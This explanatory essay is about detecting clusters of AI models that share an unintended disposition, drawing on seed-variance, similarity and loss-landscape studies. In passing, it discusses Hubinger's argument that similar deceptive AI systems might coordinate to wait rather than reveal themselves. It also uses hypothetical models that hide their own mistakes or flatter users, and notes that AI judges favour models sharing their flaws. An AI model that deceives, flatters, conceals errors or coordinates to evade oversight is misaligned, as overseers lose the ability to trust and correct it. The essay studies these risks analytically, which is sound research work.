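# Detecting clusters of AI models that share an unusual disposition

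## Models, dispositions and clusters

Companies and researchers use and test many AI models at once, and the models do not all behave alike. Developers intend some of the differences, but others emerge from training without anyone having chosen them. A cluster is a group of models that share an unintended tendency the other models lack. Very little research has tried to detect clusters directly, so most of the evidence comes from related work, such as studies of repeated training runs or of family trees among published models. Much of that work measured what models can do rather than what they tend to do.

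### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of small computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The weights are set by a training algorithm, not by hand. Whenever the model's output differs from the target, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and with many repetitions the errors become rarer.

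The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages, of which pretraining is the most expensive. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and for text the task is to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has no settled character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* points out that a base model asked for the capital of France may reply by asking for the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

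Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank responses. The score can also come from a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes between a learned judge and a program. The judge is called "learned" because a second model usually does the scoring in place of the human raters.

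*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Base training for the larger model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. The team made three variants from the base model. One reasons at length before it answers, another answers directly, and the third skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. The team also ran the later stages more than once. For one fine-tuning step, they trained four candidates in parallel, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights), before choosing what to keep. A published model can therefore have several unpublished relatives.

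### Where two models can part ways

The smallest difference between two models is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared fifty runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with the training setup otherwise unchanged. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly steady from seed to seed, but runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters (roughly, weights), and these tests measured capability. The researchers also measured gender bias, which is closer to a disposition. It varied a good deal between seeds, but they suspected that this reflected unreliable tests rather than real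 differences between the models.

Data and reward have a larger effect on a model's dispositions. Developers choose different texts for pretraining and different examples for fine-tuning, and they reward different things, sometimes unintentionally. A specification is a developer's written account of how a model should behave, so two companies with different specifications are deliberately aiming for different characters. For example, Anthropic's constitution describes the personality the company wants its chatbot Claude to have.

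Models can also be related by ancestry. One model descends from another when a developer builds it from the other's weights or trains it on the other's outputs. The second route, called distillation, can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The first route is easier to map. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One of its family trees starts from an IBM base model, granite-3.1, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen are direct children, most of them compressed copies, and only two of these have offspring of their own. The remaining 128 models all descend from those two, so many models could have inherited an unusual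 disposition that either one acquired.

It is unclear whether descendant models would inherit the disposition. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble each other, but they measured this on the models' labels and documentation, not on behaviour. Long lines of descent do see real use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads on the same site and found that 7% went to models two or more rounds of modification away from their origin.

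### What a disposition is

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A model that can point out its own mistake but tends not to has a problem with its disposition rather than its capability.

Researchers often use the word "propensity" for this. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. The usual model of a capability gives the chance of success on a task as

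P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness with which the chance rises, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Their expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model tries for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, and both do worse on average than a moderate model that tries for the $30.

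Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions to keep differences in ability from affecting the results. They then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and making claims about things they do not know. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is decent evidence that a tendency can be measured. It is weaker evidence about dispositions that arise unprompted, because the researchers had induced these tendencies and knew what they were looking for.

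Methods for measuring AI propensities are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the same approach beyond those four tendencies, with rubrics drawn from earlier psychological testing of AI. Even so, the European Union's code of practice already calls for providers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk separate from capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

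### A cluster in a table

A single model can have a disposition, but a cluster exists only within a population, the set of models being compared. The population might be models from fifty training runs, fine-tuned variants of one base model, one company's releases or models from many companies. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) argued that nobody can tell from one model whether it is typical or an outlier. They made populations of about fifty variants by switching off random sets of units in small models such as GPT-2, and found that results from single models tended to make the behaviour look more human-like than it was. The variants in each population all came from the same trained network, so this method tests how well a behaviour holds up when one model is altered, not how separately trained models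 differ.

A cluster is a subset of a population whose members resemble each other in some disposition more than they resemble the rest. To look for one, a tester puts the same prompts, or probe questions, to every model and compares the answers. Here are six imaginary models and four probe questions:

| Model | Refuses to write a threatening letter? | Asks before guessing at an unclear request? | Praises a weak poem? | Leaves its own mistake unmentioned? |
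|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | yes | no | yes | no |
| F | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, each row becomes a string of numbers, which is the model's behaviour profile. B, D and F have the same profile, 1111. They differ from A and C on one question and from E on two. If we delete the last column, A, B, C, D and F become identical and only E stands out. The cluster of B, D and F is no longer visible in the data, although the models have not changed, and the first three answers give no hint of the fourth.

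Real profiles are messier because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so the entries are rates rather than a clean yes or no. Testers also often reach a model only through a product, which may add its own filters and instructions, and two products can look alike because they use the same filter. A single summary score loses the detail in a profile. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes two training runs that differed only in how the seed shuffled the data. Their average scores on capability tests were nearly equal, at 49.49 and 49.55, but one was better at mathematics and code and the other at general knowledge and language.

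The table does not show which group is unusual, because three models mention their mistakes and three (B, D and F) do not. Calling a group unusual requires a reference set, meaning the models, people or written rules that its behaviour is compared with. If the specification requires models to admit mistakes, B, D and F are unusual relative to it. If the reference set is these six models alone, neither group is unusual, since the models are evenly split.

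### One odd model, several, or all of them

Model E is odd on its own, while B, D and F form a cluster. Praising the weak poem is also odd, at least by the standard of an honest human reader, but all six models do it, so comparing them with one another could not reveal it. Detecting it requires a reference set from outside the population.

People easily confuse separate outliers with a small cluster, and with few models it can be hard to tell which is which. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier when its final accuracy on a task lay more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the fifty runs qualified. Both were of the largest size, and they were the only runs in which the training error had suddenly spiked. They could be two separate accidents or a very small cluster. Accuracy scores alone would not have raised this question, because the shared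 spikes showed up in the training records.

Most safety testing examines one model at a time, which can miss a cluster even when the tester checks for the right behavior. Suppose ordinary models leave a mistake unmentioned in 1% of cases and the members of a cluster do so in 3%. A tester who runs 100 trials on one clustered model can expect about three omissions. But an ordinary model would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so the result gives little reason for alarm. If the tester pools 100 trials from each of ten clustered models, the expected count is 30, compared with 10 for ordinary models, which would reach 30 by chance less than once in a million times. However, pooling the results this way requires already knowing which ten models belong together.

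Stronger tendencies will show up in a single model, but a test of B does not reveal that D and F have the same flaw, or why. The table does not show who trained the models or from what. All three might share the flaw because they descend from the same base model, or because three companies used a similar reward. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison across models and some record of how their developers made them. This can be done, at least within one company. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) found that a single reward accounted for much of an odd fondness for goblins across several releases.

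The remaining questions are how small, separate variations in training could produce a distinct cluster rather than a continuous range of slightly different models, and how someone could detect such a cluster without knowing which behaviour to ask about.

There are five broad views of where clusters come from, or whether they exist. The first is that nearly all models end up with the same alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what people want of it), so a distinct group is unlikely. The second is that chance produces clusters, because the same training recipe can lead to one of a few different characters depending on the random seed. The third is that developers' choices produce them, when a reward or dataset creates an unusual trait that descendant models then inherit. The fourth is that different causes can lead models to the same character, so the members of a cluster need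 not share an ancestor. The fifth, sceptical view is that apparent clusters are noise in the tests or arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

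## The view that nearly all models will share the same alignment

If every model ends up with much the same alignment, there is no unusual group to find. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for expecting this. He was writing about the future period when AI becomes far more powerful, and he expected the systems in use then to be quite similar to one another, whether progress was fast or slow and whether one organisation or many ran them.

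### Five reasons to expect sameness

Three of Hubinger's reasons are about cost. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so an organisation that has trained one can afford to run many copies. It will adapt those copies to new jobs instead of training a new system for each. Most other organisations will find buying or licensing a copy much cheaper than training a rival. A few will still compete, such as a government that does not want to depend on another country's AI. But a failed training run at that scale is very expensive, so he expected competitors to copy the method that had already worked.

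The other two reasons concern later systems. One is that developers will use the first advanced system to help build the next, and if it is competent at alignment work, its successor should have similar alignment. Even developers who don't use it this way will probably reuse the same techniques. The other is that when smaller and more reckless groups can eventually afford an equivalent system, Hubinger thought, the leading systems will be so far ahead that the newcomers' systems will hardly matter.

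Hubinger concluded that advanced AI systems will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned, and to roughly the same degree. The first advanced system therefore matters a great deal, because later ones will probably share its faults. He also doubted that people would get a warning, because very similar deceptive systems could easily coordinate to wait for a good moment instead of giving themselves away one at a time.

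Hubinger's economic predictions have held up in part. The large family trees of models on Hugging Face look much like what he described, but several companies train their own base models when they could have licensed someone else's. He could fairly reply that he was describing a later stage.

### Alike in what?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that calling systems alike makes little sense without saying in what respect. He accepted that the arguments about cost show that systems will use similar algorithms, but not that developers will fine-tune them on similar data. He expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, and developers were already adapting GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, in different ways for different tasks. Shah still expected most systems to end up with similar alignment, but because people would put effort into making them safe.

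Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do every task its developers need. After that, he said, it only points the system at a particular task, and he did not expect it to change whether the system is aligned. Shah asked whether this was already true of GPT-3 and, if not, what would change. Hubinger replied, roughly, that later systems would pursue fairly coherent goals of their own, though he said he was unsure about this.

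Shah then asked why misaligned systems should all have the same wrong goal. Hubinger replied that copies obviously would, and that fine-tuning would mostly preserve the existing goal. A misaligned system could also pass its goal on to a successor it helped to build. He thought that even separately trained systems would usually end up with similar wrong goals, because the same training process favours the same simple substitutes for what the developers wanted. Researchers can test a version of that last claim today by repeating a training run with different seeds.

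Shah was right that anyone who calls AI systems similar has to specify in what respect. Hubinger's answer shows that he agrees, since he describes systems that share their general training but differ in their tasks. They still disagree about whether fine-tuning can change the alignment of a model that is already general. Later experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad bad behaviour, suggest that it can. These experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they used deliberately bad data, while Hubinger was talking about ordinary adaptation to a task.

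How alike models seem also depends on which models are compared. One commenter supported Hubinger by pointing out that Second World War fighter planes were all metal monoplanes with powerful propeller engines, whichever country built them. Another replied that fighter planes are very alike but vehicles in general are not.

### How alike the models' answers are

The largest studies of similarity between models looked at what they write when a request has no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed a good deal of randomness. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar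 content. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

Each model's answers to the same request were usually very similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Although DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o come from companies in different countries, they scored 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers to a request, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average.

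These numbers are hard to judge without a comparison. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests. Answers to the same request would share a topic no matter who wrote them. Jiang and colleagues call their random pairs a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, about where the averages for different models begin. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues found 61%, two to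 three times as many, so a real effect remains. However, the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, which makes it weaker evidence that different models are alike.

The count of eight models is ambiguous too. It would be one if every model wrote quite unlike the others, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. They also labelled what the models compared time to. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers as a baseline, but dropped them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

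*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with human answers from a volunteer project, which had gathered about three per prompt. The study gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 models with public weights, running each prompt 50 times per model. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's answers were. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models' answers. Models' answers were generally more uniform, relative to people's, in languages the models translated into well.

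This is the best evidence of the three that models resemble each other unusually closely, but the comparison between different models had fewer checks than the comparison within one model. Davey and colleagues repeated the within-model comparison with two other embedding models and with a simple count of shared strings of characters, and the gap remained each time. They ran the between-model comparison with only one embedding model. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, and the team controlled for length only in the within-model comparison.

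### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of comparing prose, because it is clear whether two models picked the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

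Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

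κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement observed between two models and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. As with the kappa used to compare seeds, 0 is chance level. Suppose two models choose the same answer on 90% of questions with four options each. If both are 90% accurate, chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 for being right together plus 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ for choosing the same wrong option. That comes to about 0.81, so κ is 0.46. If both are only 50% accurate, chance gives 0.33 and κ is 0.85. The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option. With it, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

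Some of this likeness could come from the tests. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Where the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will mark them all wrong, which would make accurate models look especially alike. The likeness also varies between models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) used correlations between wrong answers to sort models into a taxonomy, which would not work if they all made the same mistakes.

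### Similar answers and similar alignment

Similar wording does not establish similar alignment. The studies of wrong answers mostly measured capability. The Hivemind studies came closer to measuring a disposition, since models can write about time without mentioning rivers but tend not to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But this disposition concerns metaphors and slogans, and none of these studies tested whether a model admits its mistakes or misleads its user. In the table of six imaginary models, A and B gave the same answers to three questions but differed in whether they admitted a mistake.

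Average similarity is also a poor guide to whether a small cluster exists. If five models in a population of 100 share an odd trait, both models have the trait in only 10 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Those ten pairs could be very unusual without noticeably changing the average.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Hubinger's. Models from different companies have come to write in similar ways and make similar mistakes, more so than chance would explain. These figures don't show whether the models are equally honest or equally willing to deceive.

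### Why the comparison must come from outside

If Hubinger is right, a tester who compares a hundred models to look for an odd group will find none. That result is not reassuring, because it would be the same whether all the models were aligned or all were misaligned.

The tester needs a reference set from outside the population, as with the weak poem that all six imaginary models praised. The tester could use people, earlier models or a written specification, but each has its own weakness.

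Davey and colleagues used human answers as a baseline, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that these are becoming harder to collect. For some behaviour, it is also unclear which people to ask. For example, an assistant that a company wants to be unusually patient should not match the average person.

Earlier models are easier to question if someone has kept them. However, they may already have the trait, especially if developers trained the newer models on their outputs. They are also less capable, which can make their dispositions look more varied than they are. In the multilingual study, eight pairs of models were less similar to each other than people are, but every pair included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

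An AI model asked to judge what is odd in another model may share the odd trait. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and this preference remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

A specification does not depend on how any model or person behaves, so it can expose a fault that every model has. But it covers only what its writers thought to include, such as a requirement that a model admit its mistakes, and they are unlikely to think of forbidding an odd trait like a fondness for goblins.

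## The view that chance in training sorts models into clusters

The second view is that chance matters more than Hubinger allowed when he expected even separately trained systems to end up with similar wrong goals. On this view, a developer could run one recipe a hundred times, changing only the random seed, and get mostly ordinary models plus a few that share an unusual disposition. Neither an unusual choice by the developer nor descent from a different model would explain why those few differ.

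### Many models fit the same training data

This view is based on the idea of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that perform about equally well on held-out data (test examples from the same source as the training data). Neither the training nor the test provides a reason to choose one of these models over another, so the process returns an arbitrary one. The models can still behave very differently on other kinds of input.

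Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which the disease spreads, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people, I, changes as

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.15 and D is 20, so both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the prediction depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

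Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong thing. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped on the training images, so any model that did as well as possible on them would have used it. This resembles the situation Hubinger described, in which every model is wrong in the same way. In an underspecified task, the training data don't determine whether a model uses a shortcut, so it can depend on the random seed.

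D'Amour and colleagues then trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the models averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on damaged ones, and its score on one kind of damage only weakly predicted its score on another. If the models had split into a robust group and a fragile group, these scores should have been correlated.

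Some differences between seeds are only luck with the test questions. To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in scores with the spread they would expect if errors fell on the models at random. On ordinary photographs, the spread was about what luck would produce (p = 0.20). On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, it was too large for luck to explain (p = 0.002).

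The balance between luck and real differences can vary even between two sizes of the same model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but Jordan estimated that the real differences amounted to only 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread seemed to come from real differences.

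### A hundred copies of BERT

Developers usually adapt BERT to label text by putting a small classifier on top of it and fine-tuning the two together. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this 100 times from the same pretrained BERT, each time training the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

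On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the questions. Of the 9,815 questions, every model got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the models a harder test, called HANS, that detects when models use shortcuts instead of grammar. One such shortcut is to assume that a second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. This works for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. On those that swap subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

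The models hardly varied on some questions. Told that "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly all of them concluded that the senators helped the managers, and the best model got only 4% of such questions right. Someone comparing the 100 models with one another could easily miss this shared failure.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining too would make models vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues tried this on a different question. They pretrained a large BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women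 in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it depended on the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

Relying on a gender stereotype is a disposition, but the results on swapped sentences are harder to classify. A model that ignores word order has a habit that its training did not rule out, but it may also be unable to use word order.

Neither result shows that the models form clusters, since a range from 0% to 66% could be a smooth spread or two separate groups. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments whose results look more like separate groups. In one, the training data fitted two rules equally well. For some network designs, some runs produced networks that mostly followed one rule, while others produced networks that mostly followed the other. In another experiment, most of 5,000 small networks failed to combine what they had learned, but a few did it well.

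### Barriers between models

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for groups among McCoy's 100 models. Their method measures loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which is higher when a model's predictions are worse. Loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a possible set of weights and the height is the loss. Each trained model sits at a low point. The researchers wanted to know whether two models sit in the same valley or have a ridge between them.

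They measured the ridge as follows:

1. Take two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and blend them into αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. When α is 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values in the two models. Juneja and colleagues moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth.
2. Run each blend on the same 512 examples of the ordinary task and record its loss, L.
3. Draw a straight line between the losses of the two original models. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss rises above this line:

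barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ]

Suppose two models have losses of 0.5 and 0.6. The straight line between those losses is at 0.55 halfway along. If the halfway blend of the models has a loss of 0.85, and no other blend's loss is further above the line, the barrier is 0.30.

This measure can miss a ridge if the loss dips on either side of it. Suppose the losses along the path are 0.5, 0.2, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.5. No blend has a loss above 0.5, so the barrier is zero, even though there is a ridge in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore looked for the largest barrier on any stretch of the path, which they call the convexity gap. In this example it is 0.25, the barrier between the two dips.

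The researchers calculated the gap for every pair of models and used it as a distance. A clustering algorithm then divided the models into two groups, keeping together those with small gaps between them. They used the harder test only afterwards, to find out how the groups behaved.

The smaller group had 12 models, which treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object change places. The other 88 were more sensitive to grammar but tended to wrongly treat a complete clause inside a sentence as true. Given "If the artist slept, the actor ran", such a model concludes that the artist slept.

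Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In one, 100 models judged whether two questions mean the same thing, and the harder test contained pairs with rearranged words. In the other, 48 models judged whether English sentences are acceptable, and the harder test contained sentences from linguistics papers that were not used for the training data. The table gives average scores. The scoring method differs between tasks, but higher is always better.

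| Task | Usual test, larger group | Usual test, smaller group | Harder test, larger group | Harder test, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Is the sentence acceptable? | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The result is clearest for the first task, where the groups differed threefold on the harder test and barely at all on the usual one. In the second task, the groups differed only slightly on the harder test. The usual test separated them better, because scores within each group hardly varied. Juneja and colleagues accept that the tests people have designed may not capture what distinguishes these two groups.

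On the third task, the smaller "group" was a single model. Every large barrier among the 48 models involved this model, and it did better than all the others on the new sentences. By the definitions used here it is an outlier rather than a cluster, although more runs might have produced others like it.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) treats dividing McCoy's models by barriers as essentially the same as dividing them by scores on the harder test. The original figures support a weaker link, because although all 12 models in the smaller group scored about 16% or less, scores in the larger group varied so much that some of its members probably did as badly. Models near the edge of the larger group also behaved a little like those in the smaller one.

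Juneja and colleagues followed the models for the second task through fine-tuning to test whether the smaller groups simply needed more training. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but models near the middle of either group moved further into it, so more training made the division firmer. If this is typical, a developer could spot a model heading for an unusual group before training ends.

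But a modest change to the training can prevent chance from sorting models into clusters. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, and its fine-tuned versions did better on swapped words and showed no clear clusters. The algorithm still divided them in two, but it would divide any set of models, so its output alone is not evidence that a cluster exists. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained the classifier first and then the whole network. Earlier studies of image classifiers had mostly found that repeated runs end up in the same valley of the loss landscape.

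### A lottery in pretraining

McCoy's models all started from the same pretrained BERT, so they could only show the effect of chance during fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026) studied chance in pretraining by training 278 small models that differed only in seed (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*).

The models learned about an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The training text gave facts such as the distance between two cities, with each city named only by a code. It did not give the cities' coordinates, so a model had to work out something like a map from the relations between them. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas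 or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two regions, so a model could do well only if its map connected them.

The models' final pretraining losses all fell within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would have scored 0.10. Most models, including many that failed on the mixed questions, did well on new questions of the kind they had practised, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

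Models with lower loss did slightly better on average (correlation −0.41), but only 2 of the 15 most accurate models were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each had reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

They divided the models into four tiers:

| Tier | Accuracy on mixed questions | Models |
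|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 |
| Good | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| Boundary | 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 |

The paper chose the cut-offs for these tiers to make its results easier to discuss. Only the lowest cut-off has a clear rationale. Models that never saw the two regions related during pretraining scored at most 0.20, so a higher score suggests that a model has a map connecting them. The tiers do not show that the 278 models fall into four natural groups, or even two.

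To compare chance in pretraining with chance in fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen different seeds each. The good model always scored between 0.32 and 0.36, and the two bad ones never exceeded 0.10. The three boundary models varied more, and each scored above the 0.205 line with some seeds and below it with others. The line between the top two tiers means little, because the super model ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 with a median of 0.39, so at least half of its fine-tuned versions missed the 0.40 that defines its tier.

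The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variation among these 98 fine-tuned models. That figure is probably too high for models in general, because Yang and Park chose the seven pretrained models to cover all the tiers. With 43 pretrained models picked at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the figure was 74%.

Fine-tuned models with the same parent closely resembled one another, so a chance event in pretraining can give a family of models a common trait even if nothing about the parent looked unusual. Before fine-tuning, all 278 models performed at chance level on the new task.

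#### Initial weights and data order

Yang and Park next asked which part of the seed was responsible. They took ten of the models and paired each model's initial weights with every model's data order. This made a ten-by-ten grid with the original models on the diagonal, and they pretrained the 90 new combinations in full.

Neither the initial weights nor the data order predicted a model's score by itself. A model's original score correlated at −0.12 with the scores its initial weights produced under other data orders, and at 0.02 with the scores its data order produced from other initial weights. The best original model scored 0.41, but its initial weights averaged only 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initial weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two models it drew on had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

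So no starting point or order would reliably produce a good model. But Yang and Park ran each combination only once, and ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With ten, a true correlation of zero could easily appear as 0.5 or −0.5, and a moderate one could appear as zero.

#### Copying what is inside a model

The researchers suspected that the models differed in their internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode the cities. They tested this by copying the representation of a super model, the teacher, into two bad ones. First they continued pretraining the bad models on ordinary text with an extra penalty:

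penalty = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the activity after the fifth of the six layers when the model reads the text x. The penalty is zero when the two models' activity matches exactly. The bad models were then fine-tuned on the angle task with the penalty still in place, and their accuracy rose from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.28 and 0.27.

For comparison, they trained the same two models to imitate the teacher's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. The models' predictions became more like the teacher's, but their accuracy after fine-tuning was only 0.07. Giving imitation five times the weight raised accuracy to at most 0.11. The ability transferred with the teacher's representation but not with its behaviour.

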